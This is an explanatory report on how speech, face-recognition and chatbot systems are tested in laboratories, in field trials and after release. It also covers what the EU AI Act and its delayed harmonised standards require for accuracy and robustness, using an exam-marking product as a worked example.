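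These results are probably still somewhat better than they would be with real travelers, because volunteers aren't rushing to catch a flight or carrying tired children. Airports would also find the results hard to use directly, because DHS published the 2019 results under aliases and a buyer could not look up a product by name.

### Police cameras in London and Cardiff

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested facial recognition on real streets using volunteers whose identities it knew, so it could check the software's answers. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how NPL photographed the volunteers and sent them into the crowds at five police deployments in July and August 2022. Police were using NEC's NeoFace software to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The volunteers were left off that list so they would not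 interrupt the officers' work. The researchers kept the video and later ran it through the same software, this time with watchlists that included the volunteers and up to 178,000 other people.

At the default setting, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their walks past the camera. When it searched with still photographs of the volunteers, the same software always ranked the right person first. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the photograph search lists the closest faces whatever their similarity scores, whereas the live system reports a match only if the score reaches a set threshold. Recognition rates ranged from 83% to 94% depending on the surroundings, and from 83% to 93% depending on the group of people, with the lowest rate for those under 20. But all the volunteers under 18 came on the busiest day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter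 ones, so the effects of age and crowding could not be fully separated.

Mansfield estimated that about one passer-by in 6,000 would trigger a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. He scaled these rates down from results on a much larger watchlist. Only seven volunteers triggered false alerts with that larger list, so the true rates could easily be half or double the estimates. If 30,000 people walk past and ten of them are on a watchlist of 10,000, the police should expect about nine correct alerts and five false ones.

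The number of false alerts and their distribution across ethnic groups also depended on the threshold. At thresholds of 0.6 (the default) and above, the study found no significant imbalance between ethnic groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts became more common and affected more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones. Mansfield later told a parliamentary committee that he did not believe the police used such low settings, Biometric Update reported.

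NPL has since reused the 2022 data to test other suppliers' software. National Physical Laboratory (2025) covers Cognitec's algorithm, which searches the Police National Database for faces from sources such as CCTV, and National Physical Laboratory (2026) covers Corsight's live recognition. Both are technology tests because they use stored street footage and photographs. Testing every supplier on the same faces makes the comparison fair, but the pictures come from a few summer days, with cameras that police had set up for NEC's software.

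The Cognitec test found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results, in what DIGIT quotes as a "limited set of circumstances". NEC's perfect score on still photographs would not have ruled out this fault, because it measured whether the right person came first in the results, not who else appeared in them. Neither study included the officers who decide what to do about a match, so neither measured how often police stop the wrong person.

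### Testing chatbots at three levels

NIST applied a similar division to language models in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around someone's diet, or give travel advice. In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for instance by revealing a plot twist. In field testing, people used it to get information for themselves.

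Annotators and testers then rated the conversations, and NIST combined the ratings into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing applications with one another because their tasks differ, but within each row, results differ between the three levels of testing. Application B looked safer with fixed prompts than with people, while C looked far riskier with fixed prompts. C's fixed prompts were eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs, including one for a person with coeliac disease and one for food "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users may not have made such difficult requests. Each application's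 overall score is the highest of its three levels, so C's depends entirely on those eight prompts.

ARIA's field testing is a scenario test under the biometric definitions. Participants are asked to "suppose" that they want to plan a trip or a meal, and they don't have to act on the advice they get. Pilot scores are therefore weak evidence of what happens to someone with a nut allergy who follows the advice at home. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for certification or oversight. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

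### What counts as success

When software acts on speech, testers can measure task success, the share of attempts in which the user gets what they asked for. They usually compare the company's records after a call with the records that correct actions would have produced. Task success also counts failures that word error rate leaves out. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), for example, one voice agent completed 43.0% of its calls and another 71.0%, partly because the weaker one failed to connect on 11% of calls.

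Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, propose a stricter definition of success. In their example, a customer wants to send a parcel to 15 Oak Street, and the agent hears "fifty". If the agent places the order, then cancels it and places the right one after the customer objects, the attempt fails even though it reached the goal, because the agent took a prohibited action. Guessing an inaudible number also fails, even if the guess is right. They also count the extra turns the customer needs, because an agent could otherwise improve its success rate by asking customers to repeat everything.

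A single attempt at each task can mislead, since the same agent may succeed once and fail the next time. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task, its chance of doing so k times in a row is

pᵏ.

A system that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) gave 12 voice agents five attempts at each of 213 tasks in airline service, human resources and IT support. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 met their accuracy standard in 46.7% of attempts. It met the standard at least once in five attempts on 71.0% of the tasks, but its average chance of meeting it all five times was 28.3%. If a seller can retry failed tasks during a demonstration, the apparent success rate would tend towards 71%.

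### Noise, accents and finished tasks

A small rise in word errors can cause a larger fall in task success. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave a language model 594 spoken requests, each of which called for one action or none. With perfect transcripts, the model chose correctly for 82.3% of them. With transcripts from three speech recognisers with word error rates of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1%, it chose correctly for 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9%. Its accuracy fell by about 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points for each percentage point of word error.

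The kind of word that is wrong matters much more than how many words are wrong. Wang and colleagues took 210 of the requests and changed one word at a time. Changing a word such as "the" lowered the share of correct actions by 2.9 percentage points, changing a number by 21.9 and changing a negation by 25.7. A second language model showed almost the same pattern. Both models were small, and their much stronger successors may be better at interpreting garbled requests. But no model can recover "fifteen" from "fifty" unless something else in the call reveals the error.

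Errors also accumulate over a call. A pharmacy order might contain five details that all have to be right. If the software gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 90% of orders right (0.98⁵). If noise lowers its accuracy on each detail by four points, to 94%, its accuracy on whole orders falls by 17 points, to 73%. Reading the order back to the caller can correct some of these errors, so the effect of noise depends on how the agent handles uncertain input as well as on how accurately it recognizes speech.

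Three tests from 2026 measured such losses over whole calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that process sound directly on customer-service tasks with simulated callers. On the 114 retail tasks, the agents completed an average of 55% with clear American speech, 51% with added noise, 44% with other accents, and 38% with noise, accents and interruptions together. Accents lowered the completion rate by 1 point for Google's agent, 11 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. A rate based on 114 tasks has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the small changes could be due to chance, but xAI's fall is too large for that.

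Bogavelli and colleagues found a different weakness in the seven of their agents that used a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. French-accented callers lowered these agents' task completion by 10 points on average, café noise also by 10, and the two together by 19. The three agents that process sound directly had no significant loss of accuracy with the accent and lost 5 points or less with the accent and noise combined. Direct processing may not be enough to solve the accent problem, however, because xAI's agent in the τ-Voice test also processes sound directly.

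Among the seven agents with a separate speech recogniser, task completion correlated with the share of names, codes and dates that the recogniser got right (0.93). Word error rate is a poor substitute for that share because it weights every word equally.

The largest loss came from a television. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran 4,200 simulated calls to an electricity company through 14 agents:

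| Background | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The researchers set every background to the same low level, nominally about 25 dB quieter than the caller. Street noise at that level did no visible harm. The television ruined most calls because agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or broke off their own replies. The researchers built the connections themselves and left noise suppression off in at least two of them, so the suppliers might do better with their own settings. None of these three tests compared word error rates with completion rates, so the study of single requests by Wang and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of the two measures.

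The callers in all of these tests were computer programs with synthetic voices. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller was more patient than a person and never forgot anything. Meyer and colleagues discarded 402 calls, most of them because the simulated caller had departed from its instructions, for example by skipping a request. In the terms of biometric testing, these tests fall between the technology and scenario levels, because the conversation is live but includes no person who might lose patience in a way the programmers did not foresee.

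### Retinal screening in Thailand

Google's retinal screening in Thailand is a standard example of how tests on stored data can miss problems that appear in use. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and it had performed as well as specialists on stored photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use by nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade.

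Only two of the clinics had a screening room that nurses could darken. Darkness widens the pupils, which gives a better picture. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic, a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. Patients with a rejected image had to travel to a specialist, so some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

These were failures of lighting, connections and procedure, so they are weak evidence of how well the software read the images it accepted. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later measured its accuracy in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, which followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and was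 about as good as they were at identifying healthy patients. The 2020 findings, which come from an early deployment, are therefore a poor guide to the software's accuracy today.

### Do only field tests count?

Some people conclude from cases like this that only field tests count. Any other test requires someone to guess in advance which conditions matter, and a test set of good photographs leaves out those taken in unlit rooms. Many failures also come from how the software interacts with its surroundings, such as the queue, the internet connection or a nurse who doesn't want to send a patient on a long journey. On this view, a hospital should measure directly how a product works in its own wards and give laboratory scores no weight.

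A field test often has no correct answers to compare with. Police cannot count the wanted people whom a camera failed to recognise, because nobody knows they walked past, so NPL had to plant volunteers. Asking users does not solve this, because someone who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot see the company's database. In the electricity calls, the simulated callers considered their goal met 2,072 times, but in 1,122 of those calls the agent had not done what they asked. Even trained reviewers may be unable to tell. When ARIA's annotators assessed whether a chatbot had broken a rule, they could not decide in 111 of 741 cases (15%).

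Users also change their behaviour, which can hide a fault. Suppose a service has 900 callers who speak a standard variety and 100 who speak a strong dialect. Among the standard speakers, 810 succeed. Among the dialect speakers, 60 hang up after the first misunderstanding, and 36 of the remaining 40 succeed. Both groups have a success rate of 90% if the company counts only the callers who stayed on the line, but the dialect speakers' rate is 36% if it counts everyone. Other dialect speakers may stay on the line by switching to standard speech, and the company's records will then not show that the software has trouble with their dialect.

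Field tests also capture few examples of rare conditions. If one order in 10,000 involves both a screaming child and two medicines with similar-sounding names, a pharmacy that takes 1,000 orders a day will receive one such order every ten days on average. A laboratory can simulate hundreds in an afternoon, without the risk that a software error will lead someone to take the wrong medicine.

Field results are also specific to the site tested. A clinic with a dark room and a fast connection would have had much less trouble than most of the Thai clinics, and its results would have been of little use to them. Testing at more sites helps, but patients, staff and equipment all differ between sites, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a bad result.

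A laboratory score cannot establish how well a product works on a ward, but laboratory tests are still useful. Testers can use them to reject a bad product before anyone depends on it and to reproduce a fault until engineers understand it. Field tests expose conditions that nobody thought of, which testers can add to the next laboratory test. The order of the tests matters mainly because of cost and risk. The EU AI Act also sets specific rules for some tests in real-world conditions.

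### Silent trials and randomised trials

In a silent trial, the software processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. The pharmacy could run new software on calls that its staff are answering and compare the software's orders with theirs. This tests the software with real callers, phones and background noise, and its mistakes cannot reach a patient.

In *The silent trial - the bridge between bench-to-bedside clinical AI applications*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested their model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 on older data but 0.50 in the silent trial. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the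 image format had shifted. After corrections, the AUC in two further silent trials was between 0.85 and 0.91.

Running the software silently also limits what the trial can measure. The pharmacy's callers would be talking to a person, and people speak differently to a machine. Staff would never see the software's mistakes, so the trial could not test whether staff would catch them or come to trust the software too much.

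A randomised trial measures the effect of using the system. Researchers randomly choose which patients, clinics or days get the software, so the groups should, on average, differ only in whether they got it. In RAIDERS, a trial of retinal screening in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 275 people who needed a referral to receive either the software's result at once or a human grader's result three to five days later. In the first group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. An accuracy test could not have measured this benefit, because it came from the speed of the result.

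Randomising individual patients works badly if staff learn from the software and change how they treat all patients, including those in the control group. A trial can randomise whole clinics instead, but it then needs more patients, because patients at one clinic resemble each other, much as utterances from one speaker do. The result of a two-year trial applies to the version tested, which the supplier may have replaced twice by the end.

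### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its owner can keep checking a sample of its output. (In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asked the public how to do this for medical devices.) The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, which come only from people who noticed a mistake and reported it. With a sample of 400 calls a month and an error rate of 5%, the monthly estimate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure, but if 3% of callers speak a certain dialect, the sample will include only about 12 of them.

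The owner can therefore check more calls from small groups and correct for it afterwards. If reviewers find errors in 24 of 200 calls from dialect speakers (12%) and in 12 of 300 others (4%), the overall rate is

0.03 × 12% + 0.97 × 4% = 4.2%.

Simply pooling the 500 calls would give 7.2%. Reviewers should listen to the call before reading the software's transcript, because reading a fluent transcript first can lead them to believe they heard the same words.

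Language models can check many more calls than people can. In a calibration by Meyer and colleagues, one model agreed with a conventional program on 99.1% of 744 individual points. The team also examined the disagreements between the program and the two language models it had tried, and found that the program was right 8 times and the models 7 times. Even when the two methods agree, both can be wrong, so people still need to check a sample of the model's results, including those where it found nothing wrong.

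Watching the inputs is cheaper, because it needs no correct answers. The owner records features such as noise level, call length or type of phone and compares their distribution with the one in the original test. One common measure is the population stability index. If a share qᵢ of the test calls and a share pᵢ of recent calls fall into category i,

index = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Suppose the test calls were 60% mobile, 30% landline and 10% internet, and recent calls are 45%, 30% and 25%. The index is 0.04 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.18. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as minor and those above 0.25 as serious, but there is no particular reason to trust those thresholds for speech. A shift towards internet calls might do no harm, while a new medicine whose name resembles an old one could cause dangerous errors without changing any of these features. Outputs therefore still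 need checking when the inputs look stable, and more of them need checking when the inputs shift.

Accuracy changes most abruptly when the supplier replaces the model. Earlier versions of NEC's face recognition software identified about 72% of people on the watchlist across four deployments, and triggered more false alerts than the version tested in 2022, which identified 89%. However, a buyer cannot assume that every update will be an improvement.

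As with a change of chips, the pharmacy can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 saved calls. If the old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, the gain of 20 could consist of 50 calls that the new version fixed and 30 that it newly got wrong, and someone should listen to those 30.

Saved calls go out of date as medicines and customers change, so the pharmacy should add new ones regularly. They also can't show how callers react to the new version. To measure this, the pharmacy can first send a random 5% of live calls to the new version and compare the rates of completed orders, hang-ups and requests for a human with those on the other 95%. This works only if the supplier announces the change in advance and keeps the old version available, so the pharmacy's contract has to require both.

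## What the EU AI Act and its standards ask for

For some uses of AI, the European Union's AI Act will impose duties on every supplier similar to the tests and update notices a pharmacy can write into its own contract. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Its duties on accuracy and robustness apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most speech products are not high-risk. For those that are, the Act sets no maximum error rate, and the standards meant to supply the technical detail on accuracy and robustness have not reached a public draft.

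### Which speech products are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including education, employment and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and radio equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

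| Product | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores a spoken language exam for university admission | Yes | Education |
| App for practising pronunciation at home | Probably not | It decides nothing about anyone's education |
| Software that scores answers in a job interview | Yes | Employment |
| Software that only transcribes job interviews | Depends | The provider may be able to claim an exemption |
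| Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes | Essential services |
| Ordinary voice assistant in a smart speaker | No | Convenience, not safety |
| A shop's automated order line | No | Not on either list |

The transcription software is the hardest case. The Act exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can argue that typing up an interview is such a task. But if a recruiter compares candidates by reading the transcripts, a Scottish candidate can lose the job because the software garbled their speech, even though it doesn't score candidates. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

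*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified how the Act applies to voice assistants. Software used solely for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An outside assessment that a product needs only because of radio interference also no longer counts toward classifying it as high-risk, which matters for smart speakers because they are radio equipment.

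A voice-activated alarm for older people can fall outside the Act's accuracy duties. Its speech recogniser is a safety component, because someone may die if it misses a cry for help. But the recogniser is high-risk only if the alarm also needs an outside assessment on health or safety grounds. If no such assessment is required, the accuracy duties do not apply, even if the recogniser handles slurred speech badly.

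Voice control for a crane is regulated differently, because the amendment moved machinery to a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The provider's stated purpose largely determines a system's risk category, but a customer can change the category. A college that uses an ordinary speech recogniser to mark oral exams becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then tell the college about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the college should read the terms of use first.

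### What the provider has to do

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This refers to consistency over time, so software that makes twice as many errors with Vietnamese speakers as with German speakers every year would still count as consistent.

The same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A noisy exam hall plausibly falls under this requirement. An accent is not an error or a fault, so the articles on data, testing and instructions have to provide most of the protection for people with unfamiliar accents.

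Article 10 requires the recordings a provider uses for training and testing to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Recordings of Americans reading aloud would fail nearly all of these requirements for an English exam at test centres in Hanoi, where candidates have different accents and speak without a script.

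To check for bias, a provider may need data that EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive, such as a person's ethnic origin or speech disorder. The amended Act allows providers to use such data under strict conditions, one of which is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. Providers have a good argument that synthetic data are not enough, because Whisper has a much lower error rate on synthetic children's voices than on real ones.

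Another condition requires the provider to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This is a problem for a provider that wants to compare each new version with the last, because it needs to keep the same labelled recordings. It could ask speakers for consent to keep them, which may provide a separate legal basis. The European Union also extended the permission to providers of systems that are not high-risk, so the maker of an ordinary voice assistant can run the same checks, although this provision does not require it to.

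Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The Act does not explain this phrase, but a sensible reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as "at most 5% of candidates get a score more than one grade too low", together with a confidence level. ISO's draft allows a provider to choose its threshold after seeing baseline results. A provider that does this should run the decisive test on new recordings, because otherwise it can hardly claim that it set the threshold in advance.

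Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy metrics in the same instructions. If the provider knows that errors double when the candidate's headset has no foam cover, writing "accuracy may vary" would be a poor way to meet these duties.

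The instructions are for deployers, the organisations that use the system, not the people it assesses. But providers of most Annex III systems must also upload them to a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. An exam candidate could therefore look up the figures for speakers of her language, if the provider has published any.

Article 60 allows tests in real-world conditions before a product goes on sale. The provider needs a test plan, the approval of the national authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last up to six months and be extended once for another six, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A silent trial fits these conditions well, since the exam company could run its software beside human examiners for a season and use only the examiners' marks. But requiring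 consent may bias the sample, because candidates who worry about their accent may be the first to refuse. The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 from Annex III systems to many products under Annex I.

After release, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72). The Commission was originally going to impose a template for this plan, but it now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A plan for exam software that tracked only the average score would be of little use, because the average would barely move if the software started marking Vietnamese speakers half a grade too low.

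Many companies build such products on a recogniser made by someone else. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information and technical access that the provider needs. This requirement does not cover most free and open-source components, so a company that builds on an open recogniser may have to find its weaknesses itself.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Delays in writing the standards were one of the main reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

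A product already on the market by then does not have to meet the duties unless its design changes significantly. For example, a company that sells the first copy of its interview software in November 2027 can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could discourage improvements. Suppose the interview software has an error rate of 8% on most candidates and 20% on Scots, and a new recogniser would lower the rate for Scots to 10%. Installing it would probably be a significant change, so the company would have to meet every duty for high-risk systems, which would cost more than keeping the old recogniser. But few companies can sell speech software for long without updating it, so the exemption may not last long in practice.

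### The standards that are still missing

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't has to justify its own approach.

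CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023. Tamponi and colleagues note that the original deadline was 30 April 2025. The first standard came more than a year after that deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) announced the approval of EN 18286, on quality management, in June. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who approves a test plan, but does not help an engineer decide how many Vietnamese speakers to test.

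That kind of detail was supposed to come from prEN 18229, a series called the AI trustworthiness framework ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In the original plan, Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to an older overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Germany's standards body, DIN, registered Part 2 in May 2025, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, records that a comment period on Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026.

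The committee then split the work differently. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy or robustness among the major projects. On 4 August, accuracy and robustness returned as two new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 and Part 5. Neither entry has a draft.

The renumbering has left DIN with a misleading entry. It is titled "Part 2: Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but its summary describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on a site that tracks technology standards, confirms that Part 2 is now about transparency, so anyone who orders the draft to learn about accuracy testing will get the wrong document.

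Other parts of the framework are well ahead and have reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a full draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the part on logging entered this stage on 28 May 2026, and DIN held the German enquiry on human oversight until 7 October. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May.

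The new projects on accuracy and robustness were registered just under sixteen months before 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took about four months just to get from approval to the Official Journal. The new parts could be ready in time if the committee can reuse its earlier joint work, but providers would have almost no time to apply them. If the standards are not ready, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications".

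Two related standards, both still under development in July 2026, will cover how to measure accuracy for particular kinds of AI. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18281 Artificial Intelligence*, the computer vision standard will describe evaluation methods, explain how to choose and interpret them, and set requirements for calculating the metrics. ISO/IEC 23282 will cover how to evaluate language processing. Portail Qualité lists no major project specifically on speech recognition.

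Outsiders have trouble following how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the process more open. The request is reasonable, because a change of plan on accuracy shows up mainly as a new set of numbers in national catalogues.

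### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisor has published a non-binding guide to robustness, which it developed with companies in a Spanish pilot project and dated 10 December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guide predates the amendment and refers readers to prEN 18229-2 as the future standard on accuracy and robustness, so it needs the update that the agency has promised.

The guide's method has six steps. The provider first decides how robust the system has to be and chooses metrics. It then plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider goes back to whichever step can fix the problem. The guide mentions speech recognition only briefly, saying that the developer should show that its data are large and diverse enough for the system to cope with accents, background noise and technical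 vocabulary.

The most concrete test concerns software that helps police detect false crime reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces a random 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish list, and compares how the software classifies the original and altered versions. AESIA wants to make sure that a few keywords cannot cause the software to misclassify a report.

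The test needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but the guide omits much of what a tester would need to know, including the maximum number of classifications that may change and how many altered copies to make of each report. If one word in a 200-word report is decisive, a single altered copy has only a 5% chance of changing that word, while 20 copies have a 64% chance of changing it at least once.

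The steps also don't require the tester to count true reports classified as false separately from false reports classified as true, although the first mistake is especially serious according to the guide. Suppose the software changes its answer on 4 of 200 reports. The result is much worse if all four describe real crimes that it now dismisses than if all four are false reports that it now accepts.

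Random replacement also imitates speech recognition errors poorly. Recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, and a mistake in a negation does far more harm than one in a word such as "the", as Wang and colleagues found. If people dictate their reports, the tester should record speakers with different accents, transcribe the recordings and give the transcripts to the classifier. Testing with random replacement at 5% could easily make the classifier look safe even if the recogniser regularly turns "he didn't hit me" into "he did hit me" for speakers with one accent.

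AESIA is stricter than ISO's draft on hardware. It asks providers to test on equipment that exactly replicates the final system's memory, speed and numerical precision. Where this is impossible, the provider should set separate robustness conditions for each environment. The documentation should state the minimum acceptable value for each robustness metric. If the system can't guarantee those values, the deployer needs a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down.

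Most of the guide's "robustness metrics" are ordinary accuracy measures, such as the share of correct answers averaged over categories, so a provider has to calculate them in both normal and changed conditions.

### Should the law set minimum levels?

Like the Act, the guide leaves the provider to set the minimum values. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the Act for this, because Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds. They fear that general standards will leave so much room for interpretation that compliance becomes superficial. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also see a gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning research, and try to bridge it in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

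This is more worrying because providers of exam and interview software assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product before it goes on sale. A company could decide that misjudging 15% of Vietnamese candidates is acceptable, test against that limit and pass. A fixed minimum standard would prevent this. It would also save small companies from having to work out what "appropriate" means, and let customers assume a basic level of quality.

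But a fixed error rate means little without a fixed test. Suppose the law allowed a word error rate of at most 15% on every accent. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B would meet that limit for Scottish English on Beck and colleagues' staged calls but exceed it on Tu and colleagues' online videos. The law would therefore have to specify the recordings and the scoring rules. Developers would then fit their systems to those recordings, as some seem to have done with VoxPopuli.

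The right error limit also depends on the use. A 15% error rate may be harmless in software that only checks whether a candidate spoke for two minutes, but unacceptable in software that marks grammar. A limit that was ambitious when lawmakers agreed on it could be trivial to meet by the time it applied, and changing a law or a standard takes years. A strict limit for every accent could even lead providers to stop supporting the accents they find hardest.

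*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, acknowledges that standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says they should instead ensure that the provider's choices are demonstrably appropriate, through requirements that are clear and prescriptive but also apply across sectors. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests.

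Their layered approach seems the best option. For most systems, the law can set the test method and let the provider choose the threshold. It could require results for each group of speakers, a confidence interval for each result, a threshold set before the test and a written reason for that threshold. These requirements would work for any task and make a lax threshold easy to spot.

Fixed numbers make more sense in narrow fields where people already agree on what a correct answer is. Language exams are a good candidate, because exam boards routinely compare the marks of two human examiners. A standard could require software to agree with an examiner about as often as a second examiner does, for speakers of every major first language. This minimum would rise if examiners became more consistent, and it would not depend on the word error rate.

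The standard's future part on accuracy is unlikely to set a fixed minimum for exams, because StandICT.eu describes it as not specific to any sector. But Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would have to exist before any minimum could be set.

There is still some outside check on the thresholds that providers set. The technical documentation must explain why the chosen metrics are appropriate, and market authorities can demand to see it. Under the amended Act, bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through those authorities. This check happens only once the product is on sale, and only if someone requests the documentation.

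### The file for an exam that has to cope with accents

Suppose a company sells software that marks a spoken English exam for university admission. Candidates speak 20 different first languages and take the exam at test centres, all with the same model of headset. Until the standards arrive, the company has to decide for itself how to demonstrate compliance. Its file would need roughly the following:

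| Part of the file | What it contains | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The exam, ages, first languages, headset and noise level covered, and the candidates left out | 11, 13 |
| Data record | Number of speakers for each first language, where they were recorded, who marked them, and known gaps | 10 |
| Test plan | Metrics, limits and reasons, with a date that precedes the tests | 9 |
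| Test reports | Results for each first language and noise level, dated and signed | 9, 11, 15 |
| Instructions | Accuracy by group, and the circumstances known to reduce it | 13, 15 |
| Real-world test | Plan, approval and consent forms, if the company ran one | 60 |
| Supplier agreement | Known weaknesses of the recogniser, and notice of changes | 25 |
| Monitoring plan | How many exams human examiners re-mark, and what result triggers action | 72 |

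Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation once the Commission has produced it. Companies must also keep the documentation current. If a company replaces the recogniser or moves it to different chips, it should repeat the tests and add the new results.

Word error rate is the wrong main measure for this product. A recogniser can mishear correct English, which harms candidates, but it can also correct their mistakes, which helps them. If a candidate says "my child no is well" and the transcript reads "my child is not well", the software will award marks for grammar the candidate didn't use. The company should therefore compare the final marks with those of trained examiners, measuring both the share of marks that are close to the examiners' and the average difference for each first language. Random errors of half a grade in either direction are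 bad, but consistently marking one group half a grade too low is worse because it would keep qualified people out of university.

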